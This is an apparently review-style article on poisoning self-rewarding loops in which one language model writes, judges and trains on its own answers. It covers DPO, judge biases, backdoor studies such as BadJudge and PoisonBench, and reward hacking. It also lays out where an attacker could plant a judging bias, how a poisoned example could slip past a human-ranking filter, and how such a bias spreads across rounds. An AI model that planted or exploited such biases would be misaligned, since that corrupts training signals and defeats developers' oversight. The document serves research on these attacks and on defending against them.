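# Poisoning in self-rewarding loops where one language model is both policy and judge

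## How one model can generate, judge and retrain itself

A self-rewarding language model writes responses to prompts, scores them, and trains on its own scores. In a self-rewarding loop, this cycle repeats, and the model trained in each round writes and scores the responses in the next. Developers adopted these loops because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a grader that improves along with the model might improve it more than a fixed set of human labels could.

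This arrangement is vulnerable to tampering with how the model scores. If someone makes it give responses with some feature, such as a product name or a political slant, more points than they deserve, this corrupts both the training signal and the model that will produce the next round's signal. Nobody yet knows whether a bias planted this way would persist, grow or fade over many rounds. No published experiment seems to have poisoned the judge inside such a loop and followed the consequences, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

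The *policy* is the model when it writes responses, and the *judge* is the model when it scores or compares them. In a self-rewarding loop, both roles use the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Only the prompt differs, depending on whether the model is to write a response or grade one.

### Preference pairs and DPO

Training a chat model on preferences usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate good example responses. The fine-tuned model then writes two responses to each of many prompts, and human labelers mark the better one as chosen and the other as rejected, forming a *preference pair*. Developers use these pairs to train a *reward model*, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. This training normally assumes that the probability of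 a person choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards (the Bradley-Terry model). Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for diverging from the original fine-tuned model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their argument starts from the fact that the objective "reward minus penalty" has a known best solution. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, times a constant, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.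 When two responses to the same prompt compete, the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from preference pairs, and training that minimizes it goes by the name of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The term $h(x, y)$ is the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a reference model, normally a copy of the model from before training. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to that reference. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any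 number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all pairs. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference. Pairs that the model currently orders wrongly affect the weight updates more than pairs it orders correctly.

The DPO formula doesn't include the judge's scores, so once the judge has chosen a response, DPO treats a small difference in score the same as a large one. A small judging error can therefore flip the label of a close pair, just as a large error would.

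### A language model as the judge

DPO still needs someone to choose the better response in each pair. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, studied using a strong language model to do this, which they called LLM-as-a-judge. The judge may compare two responses, score a single response, or grade a response against a reference solution in its prompt. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

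They also found systematic errors. When they padded 23 list-style answers with reworded copies of the same items, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version as better 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4's verdict stayed consistent in only 65% of cases. GPT-4 also sometimes misgraded answers to elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked directly, because the answers it was grading misled it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) still reports systematic biases in newer judges, and finds that the bias towards long answers varies between model families. An auditor looking for a planted bias would have to pick it out from among biases like these, which nobody planted.

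### A frozen reward model and a judge that moves

In the conventional pipeline, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains. With enough optimization, the policy learns to exploit the reward model's fixed errors, so its reward rises while real quality stalls or drops. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the usual remedy of periodically collecting new human feedback and training a new reward model on it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated that remedy, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. Over-optimization shrank from one round to the next as the reward models became more accurate, but the improvement levelled off after three iterations. In this setup, the reward model changes each round because it is trained on new labels from an outside source.

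A self-rewarding judge changes every round without new human labels. A frozen reward model cannot get worse while the policy trains, but it cannot improve either, which is why Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) wanted the judge to change in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on safety questions and flipped some of the model's correct labels in the first round only. In later rounds, the judge was either the current model or a saved copy of the original. When 72.1% of the first-round labels were still correct, answer quality, as scored by GPT-5, fell by a further 12.8 points by the third round with the current model as judge and by 0.1 points with the original. When 17.0% were correct, the further losses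 were 48.8 and 6.0 points.

This is good evidence that a shared judge that changes during training can amplify an early corruption. It is weaker evidence about planted biases, for two reasons. First, Zhu and colleagues flipped correct labels at random, so the errors did not favour any particular feature of the responses. Second, their frozen judge was clean, because they had corrupted only the labels, not the original model. If an attacker had already altered the original model, freezing it would have preserved the bias.

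### The algorithm, step by step

Yuan and colleagues built the loop that later work most often extends or reruns. It starts with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta labeled $M_0$, and two small sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked.

The larger seed set holds 3,200 instruction examples, each a prompt with a top-ranked human response. The smaller one holds 1,630 judging examples, each of which gives the model an instruction, a response and a scoring guide, and trains it to write a short justification followed by a score out of 5. Open Assistant had human rankings but no such justifications, so Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the instruction examples and had that model write the evaluations. They kept an evaluation only if its scores put the responses in the same order as the human rankings. They also discarded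 some examples with a score of 4, which was far too common, and held back 541 examples for testing. Human judgment therefore entered the judge's training as a filter on model-written text, and this filter checked the order of the scores but not the reasoning in the justifications.

Fine-tuning $M_0$ on both seed sets gives $M_1$, the first model that can both answer and grade. A round then runs as follows.

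1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts. The loop never updates this model.
2. The current model writes four candidate responses to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ.
3. The same model grades each candidate. The scoring guide adds up points: one for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for a useful answer to its basic elements, a fourth for a clear and well-organized reply in the manner of an AI assistant, and a fifth for an expert answer tailored to the user. Because single scores vary, the model grades every candidate three times and the procedure takes the average.
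4. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. If their scores are equal, the procedure drops the pair.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, with $\beta$ set to 0.1.

The trained model then serves as both policy and judge. Judgments by $M_1$ produced 3,964 pairs, which trained $M_2$. Judgments by $M_2$ produced 6,942 pairs, which trained $M_3$. If each round uses its starting model as the DPO reference, as is normal, the penalty keeps $M_3$ close to $M_2$ rather than to $M_1$.

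The loop relied partly on an outside model. During DPO, Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare each checkpoint's responses with the previous one's on 253 validation examples. They used these comparisons to decide when to stop training. Claude 2 labelled none of the training pairs, but it influenced which checkpoint each round passed to the next. It was therefore a modest *outside anchor*, a source of judgment that the loop does not update.

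### One prompt through one round

In this example, which uses invented scores, the current model writes four answers to the prompt "How do I keep basil alive on a windowsill?" and grades each three times.

| Candidate | Three scores | Average | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, a little thin | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | unused |
| B: correct but rambling | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | unused |
| C: specific on light, water and pruning | 5, 4, 4 | 4.33 | chosen |
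| D: mostly about outdoor gardens | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 | rejected |

Only the prompt, answer C and answer D enter the training set. The loop discards answers A and B, all twelve scores and the justifications for those scores.

Before the first update, the model is identical to its reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss for this pair is $-\log \sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose training then makes C about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference (a log-ratio of +2) and D about one-twentieth as probable (a log-ratio of −3). The difference between the log-ratios is 5, which becomes 0.5 when multiplied by $\beta$, and the loss drops to about 0.47. The model is now more likely to write specific answers about light and pruning on this prompt, and probably on similar ones.

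Only the highest and lowest scores matter. In this example, wrongly giving B an extra point would have changed nothing, while giving A one would have put it above C and made it the chosen answer. Because the same judge scores all four candidates, a uniform change in its strictness also has no effect on the ranking, at least away from the ends of the scale. This partly answers Zheng and colleagues' concern that single-response scores may become unstable when the judge model changes. However, a judge that becomes more generous towards only one kind of answer does distort the ranking.

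### How the judge changes without judging examples

After the seed stage, no training data shows the model how to judge. The preference pairs contain prompts and responses, and Yuan and colleagues note that these do not tend to resemble judging examples. Learning to write differently still changes how the model judges, because DPO adjusts the weights that both roles share.

In their experiment, the side effect was mildly beneficial. On the held-out Open Assistant examples, the share of response pairs that the model ranked in the same order as people had rose from 78.7% for $M_1$ to 80.4% for $M_2$ and 81.7% for $M_3$. Other measures of judging were less steady. Of the responses that the model gave a perfect score, the share that humans had also ranked highest rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%. Yuan and colleagues hypothesize that a model that follows instructions better will also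 follow the instruction to judge better. This is plausible, but GPT-4 had trouble grading problems that it could solve, so the two skills may not always improve together.

The seed judging data improved the judge far more than the loop did. A model trained only on the instruction examples agreed with human orderings 65.1% of the time. Adding the 1,630 judging examples raised agreement by 13.6 points, and everything that followed added 3.0. When Yuan and colleagues ran the loop without the judging examples, the model often failed to produce a score in the right format, and the scores it did produce bunched at 4. Most prompts therefore yielded no usable pair. The two rounds produced only 541 and 429 pairs, and the resulting models lagged well behind those trained with the judging examples. Agreement also depended on the wording of the scoring guide. The same instruction-only model reached 65.1%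 with the additive guide but only 26.6% with a multiple-choice guide from earlier work.

These results suggest that an attacker could have a large effect on the model's judging by making a small change at the seed stage or in the judge prompt. They don't show how long such an effect would last. Every seed judgment in these runs had passed the check against human rankings, and the experiments measured general agreement with people, which a bias tied to one rare feature might barely change.

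### What the first loop gained

The main results, now of historical interest, come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Training added | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | seed data | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| $M_2$ | 3,964 pairs judged by $M_1$ | 15.38% | 80.4% |
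| $M_3$ | 6,942 pairs judged by $M_2$ | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The gains in the table come from two passes of generating, judging and training, which is a short run for drawing any conclusion about persistence. Yuan and colleagues describe three iterations because they count $M_1$, which comes from ordinary fine-tuning on seed data, as the first.

The researchers also compared responses to 50 instructions themselves, blind, and agreed with GPT-4 that the model had improved. Part of the gain may reflect response length, which on average more than doubled between $M_1$ and $M_3$. Mathematics and logical reasoning hardly improved, and scores on several standard benchmarks fell slightly.

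Later reruns have had mixed results. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, applied the original method to mathematics for one more round. Average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.1% with a 7-billion-parameter model, with a dip in between, and fell from 57.1% to 55.8% with a 72-billion-parameter one. Much of that change comes from two small competition sets on which a single problem is worth several points, and the larger model's scores on the larger benchmarks barely changed. Zhu and colleagues ran the loop on safety questions without any attack. Three of their four models improved slightly or held steady, but the answer quality of Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest, fell from 88.6% to 45.4% over three rounds. Because some models deteriorate without an attack, anyone testing a planted bias would need to run an unpoisoned loop for comparison.

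Yuan and colleagues called their findings preliminary. They had run three iterations in a single setting and did not know how the effect would scale with more iterations or with other models. They did not evaluate safety, and they left open whether reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit flaws in its reward, could happen inside the loop.

### Other forms of self-reward

Several variants change what the model judges or how. Zhang and colleagues have the model compare candidate next steps in a mathematical solution, so each preference pair contains two steps rather than two whole answers. Meta-rewarding trains the judge directly by adding a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares its own judgments. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) replaces the separate reward model with the policy itself, which scores responses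 against a list of criteria, but tested this only on medical questions.

Other methods use no written judgment. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for a response is the log-probability that the current model assigns to it. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses majority-vote training, in which the model answers the same question many times and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. These methods have no scoring guide or judging examples, so an attacker who wants to bias the rewards would have to change the probabilities the model assigns to responses.

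Most loops with a written judgment still rely on people in some way. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, observes that many of them retain a supervised starting stage, human-written prompts or a human-defined judging format. Self-judgment has also been used to train DeepSeek-V3, a large production model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the developer used the model's own judgments as feedback on open-ended questions during alignment, and combined several votes per question to make them more reliable. Voting raised the model's average score on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, from 87.0 to 89.6. Voting averages out random errors in judging, but it would not remove a bias that pulls every vote the same way.

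## What it means to poison a judge that is also the policy

A judge may pull every vote the same way because of an ordinary flaw, or because somebody arranged it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a useful starting point for separating the two. They model a judge's score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

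$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the response, $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\epsilon$ is random noise.

A *planted judging bias* is a part of $B$ that someone put there on purpose. Measuring it requires comparing the tampered judge with a clean twin, a judge built from the same model and data without the tampering. If the tampered judge scores answers with some feature half a point higher than its twin does, and the two score all other answers the same, the planted bias is half a point for that feature. Researchers can train both judges, but a developer who suspects tampering usually has no clean twin to compare against.

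The definition excludes attacks that trick an unaltered judge. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) treats a judgment as depending on the model's weights, the responses being evaluated and the surrounding context, such as the scoring guide. Planting a bias means changing the weights or the context. A response with embedded instructions to the judge changes neither, and the judge is no worse afterwards.

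### Honest errors, drift and backdoored policies

A judge that nobody has tampered with can have flaws as damaging as planted ones. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the policy had learned to write only short openers such as "Thought process:". The judge, an untampered Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently rewarded these openers.

A flaw in the judge has no effect until the policy writes something that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a pattern's *exposure* as how often the policy writes it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. One of the paper's judges accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of maths problems. But the unmodified policy almost never wrote such patterns. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of 14 known exploits, and it exploited no flaws in three runs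 against the most vulnerable judge. After Lyu and colleagues added the exploits to the policy's fine-tuning data, the policy exploited a flaw in 12 of 33 runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure.

The judges in these runs were separate from the policy and never changed. In a self-rewarding loop, the same seed data trains both roles, so an attacker might be able to raise both halves of the exposure at once. This is an inference from the shared weights, and these runs could not test it.

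Drift is a change in judging that develops over rounds without anyone planting it. A bias planted before the loop starts is present from the first round, so comparing the starting judge with an otherwise identical unpoisoned model would distinguish the bias from later drift. The comparison gets harder with each round because a planted bias can also drift.

A backdoor in the policy changes what the model writes even if no one tampers with a judge. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) altered 3% of a set of preference pairs so that the chosen response mentioned a target, such as Tesla or Starbucks, whenever the user's query contained a trigger. They then trained 22 models with DPO. When the trigger was present, Llama-2-7B mentioned Starbucks 95 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but Tesla only 4 points more often. Averaged over four targets, the effect ranged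 from under 1 point to 82 points across models. The experiment involved no judge, so it did not measure whether the models would also give higher scores to answers that mention Starbucks.

There is some evidence that a model can learn to prefer poisoned responses without reliably writing them. This would hardly matter in a conventional pipeline, but in a self-rewarding loop the backdoored policy also grades the next round's answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which 10% of the DPO pairs were poisoned. The models learned the poisoned preference, measured by which response in a pair they gave the higher probability, but the attack succeeded on only 30% of held-out prompts with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. A model could therefore look nearly clean in what it writes and still rank the attacker's answers first. The experiment measured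 preference through probabilities rather than written verdicts, so the result applies most directly to loops that use the model's own log-probabilities as the reward.

### Always on, or waiting for a trigger

An always-on bias acts whenever its feature appears. Wang and colleagues built such biases by adding a fixed bonus to a judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a set output structure. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, against each of these judges on two datasets. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to exploit the bias, and its score with the bonus kept rising while its score without it stalled or fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features in the other two were too rare in those datasets for the model to find.

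On instruction-following data, the model began exploiting the word bias around step 116 and the self-praise bias around step 478. The word bias rewarded a feature that already tended to accompany good answers. An attacker could therefore get faster results by rewarding something good answers often contain, which would also make the bias harder to notice.

A triggered bias stays silent until a particular word or pattern appears. Where the trigger sits matters more in a self-rewarding loop than it does on a leaderboard, because the loop compares responses to the same prompt. Let $t(x)$ be 1 when the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. If the tampered judge adds a bonus $\alpha\, t(x)$, all four candidates receive it, and like any uniform change in strictness it leaves their order alone. For a prompt trigger to have any effect, it must change how the judge treats some difference between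 the responses:

$$b(x, y) = \alpha \, t(x)\, f(y)$$

Here $b$ is the planted bias, and $f(y)$ is 1 when the response has the feature the attacker wants to reward. The bias term in Wang and colleagues' formula depends only on the response, so it has to become $B(x, y)$ to cover this case. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes a test for this kind of tampering. The test inserts the trigger into the shared prompt, leaves both responses unchanged, and checks whether the reward model's preference flips.

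A bias that depends only on a feature of the response can affect the judge's choice on any prompt, but only if the candidates differ in that feature. If each of four candidates has the feature with probability $p$, independently, the probability that some have it and some lack it is $1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$. This is about 4% when $p$ is 1%, 88% when $p$ is 50%, and zero when every response has the feature.

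### Three test cases

A judge might add half a point to answers about running shoes that name a certain brand. This bias is always active and depends on what the response says. Swapping the brand for a competitor's in otherwise identical answers would expose it, provided the tester thinks of trying that brand. If a clean twin of the model favours the brand just as much, perhaps because pretraining text praises it, the bias is an ordinary error rather than poisoning. If the judge scores both versions alike but the model keeps writing the brand name, the fault is in the policy. These tests work best before the first round of training. Once the loop has trained on biased scores, the policy may also name the brand more often, and its output then no longer shows whether the attacker tampered with the judge or the policy.

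Length is a harder case because it varies by degree, so the bias is a slope instead of a fixed bonus. Longer answers are also sometimes better, so $r_{\text{true}}$ changes too. Ordinary judges already tend to favour length, and responses more than doubled in length during Yuan and colleagues' untampered run. Attackers can also plant this preference. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an earlier attack, RankPoison, that poisoned preference data and greatly lengthened the trained model's outputs. Growing length alone would therefore never show that someone had tampered with a judge. The evidence would have to be a gap between the suspect loop and a clean one, and the slope might have to be steep for that gap to be detectable.

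The third judge errs only when a rare phrase appears. If the phrase has to appear in the response, the bias may have no effect, because the policy will almost never write the phrase unprompted. If it has to appear in the prompt, the attacker needs a way to put it there, but the bias then affects how the judge evaluates every candidate response to that prompt.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested the prompt version with a separate reward model. In some of the human comparisons, they added a trigger word to the prompt and marked the more harmful response as preferred. Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) cut the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer response from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed about the same even with 10% of the data poisoned, so a standard accuracy test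 would not have revealed the poisoning.

Transferring the behaviour to the policy required poisoning about 5% of the data, ten times as much as corrupting the reward model did, and depended on the reinforcement learning stage reusing the attacker's prompts. Rando and Tramèr attribute the difficulty to the two training stages and to the attacker's lack of control over what the policy writes. A self-rewarding loop removes the first obstacle, because the corrupted judge and the policy share their weights from the start, but the attacker still doesn't control what the policy writes.

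### What BadJudge planted, and how well it worked

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that someone can plant a bias in a language-model judge, in *BADJUDGE*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 100,000 examples of graded answers to make a judge that scores from 1 to 5. They also trained a separate model, standing in for the attacker's entry on a leaderboard, to include a trigger in every answer. The trigger was a rare word, a writing style or a sentence structure. In the main experiments they poisoned 10% of the judge's training data, under three levels of access. The results below are for the rare word, on 80 test prompts.

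| Attacker's access | What the attacker chooses | Average score, clean judge | Average score, poisoned judge | Share of answers given a 5 by the poisoned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, such as text planted on websites | the text of the examples | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Partial, such as a malicious annotator | the text and the scores | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0% |
| Full, such as tampered weights | the text, the scores and which examples to poison | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

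GPT-4o-mini, as an independent judge, gave the attacker's answers about 1.6 on average, so the inflated scores did not reflect quality. Tong and colleagues conclude that severity rises with access. This holds for the rare-word trigger but not for the writing-style trigger, which raised the average score to 4.62 with partial access and 4.00 with full access. With minimal access, neither of the subtler triggers raised the score.

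With full access, poisoning 1% of the data (about 1,000 of 100,000 examples) tripled the attacker's score, from 1.4 to 4.6, according to the main text. A fuller table in the appendix has the score rising from 2.03 to 4.54, which is closer to doubling. In the same table, the judge's exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell from 45% to 22.5%, a drop that a routine check might catch.

The attack carried over to other kinds of judge, again with 10% poisoning:

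- A toxicity judge, a small Llama Guard model, passed 82.9% of triggered unsafe prompts as safe. It had already passed 45.0% of them before the attack, so the backdoor added about 38 points. The abstract gives 89% for the same result. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 92.7%.
- A model that ranks documents for a search system put the poisoned document first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, up from 0.7%.
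- A judge that compares two answers chose the attacker's 95% of the time with the rare word and full access, up from 22.5%. Style and sentence-structure triggers failed in this format, and the attacker's win rate fell.

That last failure matters for self-rewarding loops because many of them rely on comparisons. Another test by Tong and colleagues, in which they moved the trigger out of the answer, matters too. The judge gave the top score to 60% of answers when the rare word was in the instruction and to 67.5% when it was in the scoring guide. That is a serious attack on a leaderboard, but it would probably backfire in Yuan and colleagues' loop, because a judge that gives all four candidates a 5 produces a tie, and the loop drops tied pairs.

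In Tong and colleagues' experiments, the judge never trains itself, and the attacker owns a second model that always supplies the trigger. The experiments show that an attacker can plant a bias in a judge, sometimes with little data. They don't test what happens in later rounds of training, or whether a biased judge would start to write what its bias rewards.

### Where poison can enter the loop

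| Entry point | What the attacker must control | Role affected first | Route to the other role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed judging examples | some of the scored evaluations, or the human rankings that filter them | judge | shared weights, then biased preference pairs |
| Seed instruction examples | some example prompts and responses | policy | shared weights, and the model that writes the seed judgments |
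| Starting checkpoint | the weights that the developer downloads | either or both | none needed |
| Source of prompts | the prompts, or the model that writes them | neither | activates a trigger that is already in place |
| Scoring guide | the wording of the judge prompt | judge | biased preference pairs |

In Yuan and colleagues' set-up, the seed instruction examples trained the policy and had two other uses. The model that wrote the seed judgments had trained on those examples alone, so a slant in them could also bias the judging data. The prompt-writing model also saw six seed instructions and two generated ones as examples for each new prompt. If 1% of the seed instructions contained a trigger phrase and they were drawn at random, about 6% of these sets of examples would include at least one. The prompt-writing model might not copy the phrase, however, and new prompts had to pass filters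 for keywords, length and similarity.

A tampered starting checkpoint gives the attacker the most freedom, because inspecting the seed data would not reveal it. However, the developer fine-tunes the checkpoint afterwards, which may overwrite part of the bias.

An attacker who controls only the prompts cannot plant a bias, but can determine whether an existing one has any effect, by including its trigger or by choosing how hard the problems are. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, policies exploited their judges only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. Yuan and colleagues used a fixed model to write prompts in their main runs but showed that the newly trained model can write them instead, in which case a poisoned model would also write the prompts that trigger its own bias.

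The scoring guide is the easiest part to reach, because editing it requires no access to data or weights. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for natural-looking edits to a judge's guide that preserved its accuracy on a benchmark but made its verdicts worse on targeted data. Accuracy on that data fell by up to 9.5% for helpfulness and 27.9% for harmlessness, and policies trained with DPO on the resulting labels picked up the bias. They call this effect "preference drift", but when someone steers it deliberately, it is a planted bias. Restoring the original guide repairs the judging when the judge is a separate model, but in a self-rewarding loop the judge has already been trained on the bad verdicts.

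### What a check against human rankings would stop

Yuan and colleagues' filter on the seed judging examples checked only whether the scores followed the human ranking. Suppose people ranked three answers A, B and C, from best to worst. If an attacker adds a brand name to C and gives it a 5, the scores no longer follow the ranking and the filter removes the example. If the attacker instead adds the name to A and gives A a 5, the scores still follow the ranking, so the example stays in the data and pairs the brand with a top score. Yuan and colleagues later removed some examples with a score of 4, which would, if anything, increase the poisoned example's share of the data.

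The filter therefore blocks crude mislabelling and limits the attacker to something close to BadJudge's minimal access, where the trigger appears only in answers that deserve their high scores. This was the weakest of the three attacks, raising the average score by about one point when the trigger was a rare word and not at all with the subtler triggers, even with 10% of the data poisoned. The attacker in the loop would have slightly more freedom, since raising A from 3 to 5 also preserves the order.

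An attacker can also avoid the filter by adding examples after the filtering step. One who can corrupt the human rankings can make the filter discard honest evaluations and keep slanted ones. If the attacker has tampered with the checkpoint, the filter helps only if the attacker's feature, which could be a rare phrase, happens to appear in the seed data. The filter would then remove judgments in which the bias had changed the order, and training on the remaining examples might even reduce the bias.

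Yuan and colleagues' seed set has only 1,630 judging examples, so 1% of it would be about 16. BadJudge's 1% was about 1,000 examples, more than half the size of that seed set. Sixteen examples might be enough if a judge learns a bias from the *share* of its training data that carries it, but almost certainly not if it needs a certain *number* of examples. BadJudge varied the share within a training set of fixed size, so its results don't show which is true.

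## How a judging bias passes from one round to the next

Suppose the attack has worked, and the model that starts the first round scores answers with some feature higher than its clean twin would. The loop passes this bias on only if four things happen in order:

1. The policy writes some candidates with the feature and some without it.
2. The bias changes which candidate becomes the chosen or the rejected response.
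3. Training on the resulting pairs makes the policy write the feature more often.
4. The updated model, acting as judge, still favours the feature.

If the chain breaks at either of the first two steps, the training data are the same as a clean loop's, and the bias can remain in the weights without any effect. If it breaks at the last step, the policy has learned the habit, but the judge no longer shows the bias that produced it.

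### Candidates that differ

How often the candidates differ in a feature depends on how common it is and on how many candidates the model writes. If a share $p$ of responses has the feature and each prompt gets $N$ independent candidates, the share of prompts with a mixed set is

$$E_N(p) = 1 - (1-p)^N - p^N$$

The table shows the results of this exposure formula for four candidates (the number in Yuan and colleagues' loop) and for eight, assuming that the bias determines the pair whenever the candidates differ.

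| Share of responses with the feature | Prompts with a biased pair, four candidates | Biased pairs per 4,000 prompts, four candidates | Prompts with a biased pair, eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 16 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 158 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 34% | 1,375 | 57% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 3,500 | 99% |
| 90% | 34% | 1,375 | 57% |
| 0% or 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A feature the judge favors spreads slowly at first, then faster as it becomes common, and stops spreading once every candidate has it. While the feature is rare, doubling the number of candidates roughly doubles the number of biased pairs.

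Real loops will often produce fewer than the formula predicts. Yuan and colleagues sampled each token only from the most probable ones that together held 90% of the probability. A word that always falls outside that set never appears in a candidate, however much the judge would reward it. The formula also assumes the feature is equally likely on every prompt. If a model names a brand in every answer about running shoes and in no other answer, the candidates for any one prompt never differ in this feature, even if half of all prompts are about running shoes.

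Planting the bias in the judging examples may not make the policy produce the favored feature. When Yuan and colleagues added judging examples to the seed data, the resulting model won 30.5% of comparisons against a model trained on instruction examples alone and lost 30.9%. But those judging examples contained no planted bias, and the comparison measured overall quality, so it could have missed a change in how often the model used one word.

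### Biases that spread through unrelated text

A bias can also spread through responses that never mention its subject. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen2.5-7B write number sequences and a second copy label them. The second copy had a system prompt saying it loved a certain animal. For each prompt, its labels favored the sequence whose probability rose most under the animal prompt compared with a neutral one, and rejected the sequence whose probability rose least. After training on these labels, the first copy preferred the animal more strongly in multiple-choice questions than a control model did. Swapping the labels shifted its preference in the opposite direction.

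An ordinary self-rewarding loop doesn't compare the biased judge with a neutral one, which would isolate the bias. Kim and Choi (2026) showed in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a bias can pass to the policy without this comparison. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to one prompt and rewards each according to how its score compares with the rest of the group. Two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the same base model, given a preference for one animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning. The reward was the log-probability that this judge assigned to the list.

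Kim and Choi paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal, and measured how far the two trained models diverged. Of 46 usable combinations of model, judge, text type and animal pair, 17 showed a transfer towards the judge's preferred animal at a 5% false-discovery rate. The effects were small, with the relative probability of the two animals' names typically differing between paired runs by a factor of about 1.07. The animal that the model named in sampled answers changed in only two combinations, and that result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

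These experiments loosen the first requirement less than they seem to, because the candidates did differ in something the judge scored. Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with the animal's name, and judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller ones. These patterns carried the bias in the training data, although an auditor searching it for "elephant" would find nothing.

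### Changing the outcome of a pair

A bias can change which answer is chosen or rejected only if the set of candidates is mixed and the bias is large enough. In the basil example, neighbouring average scores were two-thirds of a point apart, so a half-point bonus would change neither the chosen nor the rejected answer, whichever candidates received it. But a full point for D would lift it above B and make B the rejected answer.

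A small bias mainly affects choices between candidates with similar scores, and it has the most effect when a clean judge would score them equally. Suppose that all four candidates deserve a 4 and only one has the feature that the biased judge favors. A clean judge gives them all the same score, so the loop drops the prompt. The biased judge breaks the tie and creates a new training pair, in which one answer is preferred only because it has the feature. At the top of the scale, the bias may have no such effect, because an answer that already earns a 5 cannot receive a bonus.

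If the feature has nothing to do with quality, a clean judge will choose the answer that has it about half the time, so the pairs for and against the feature roughly cancel in training. Out of 1,000 pairs that differ in the feature, a bias that flips 100 in its favour turns an even split into 600 against 400, leaving a net 200 pairs that train the model towards the feature.

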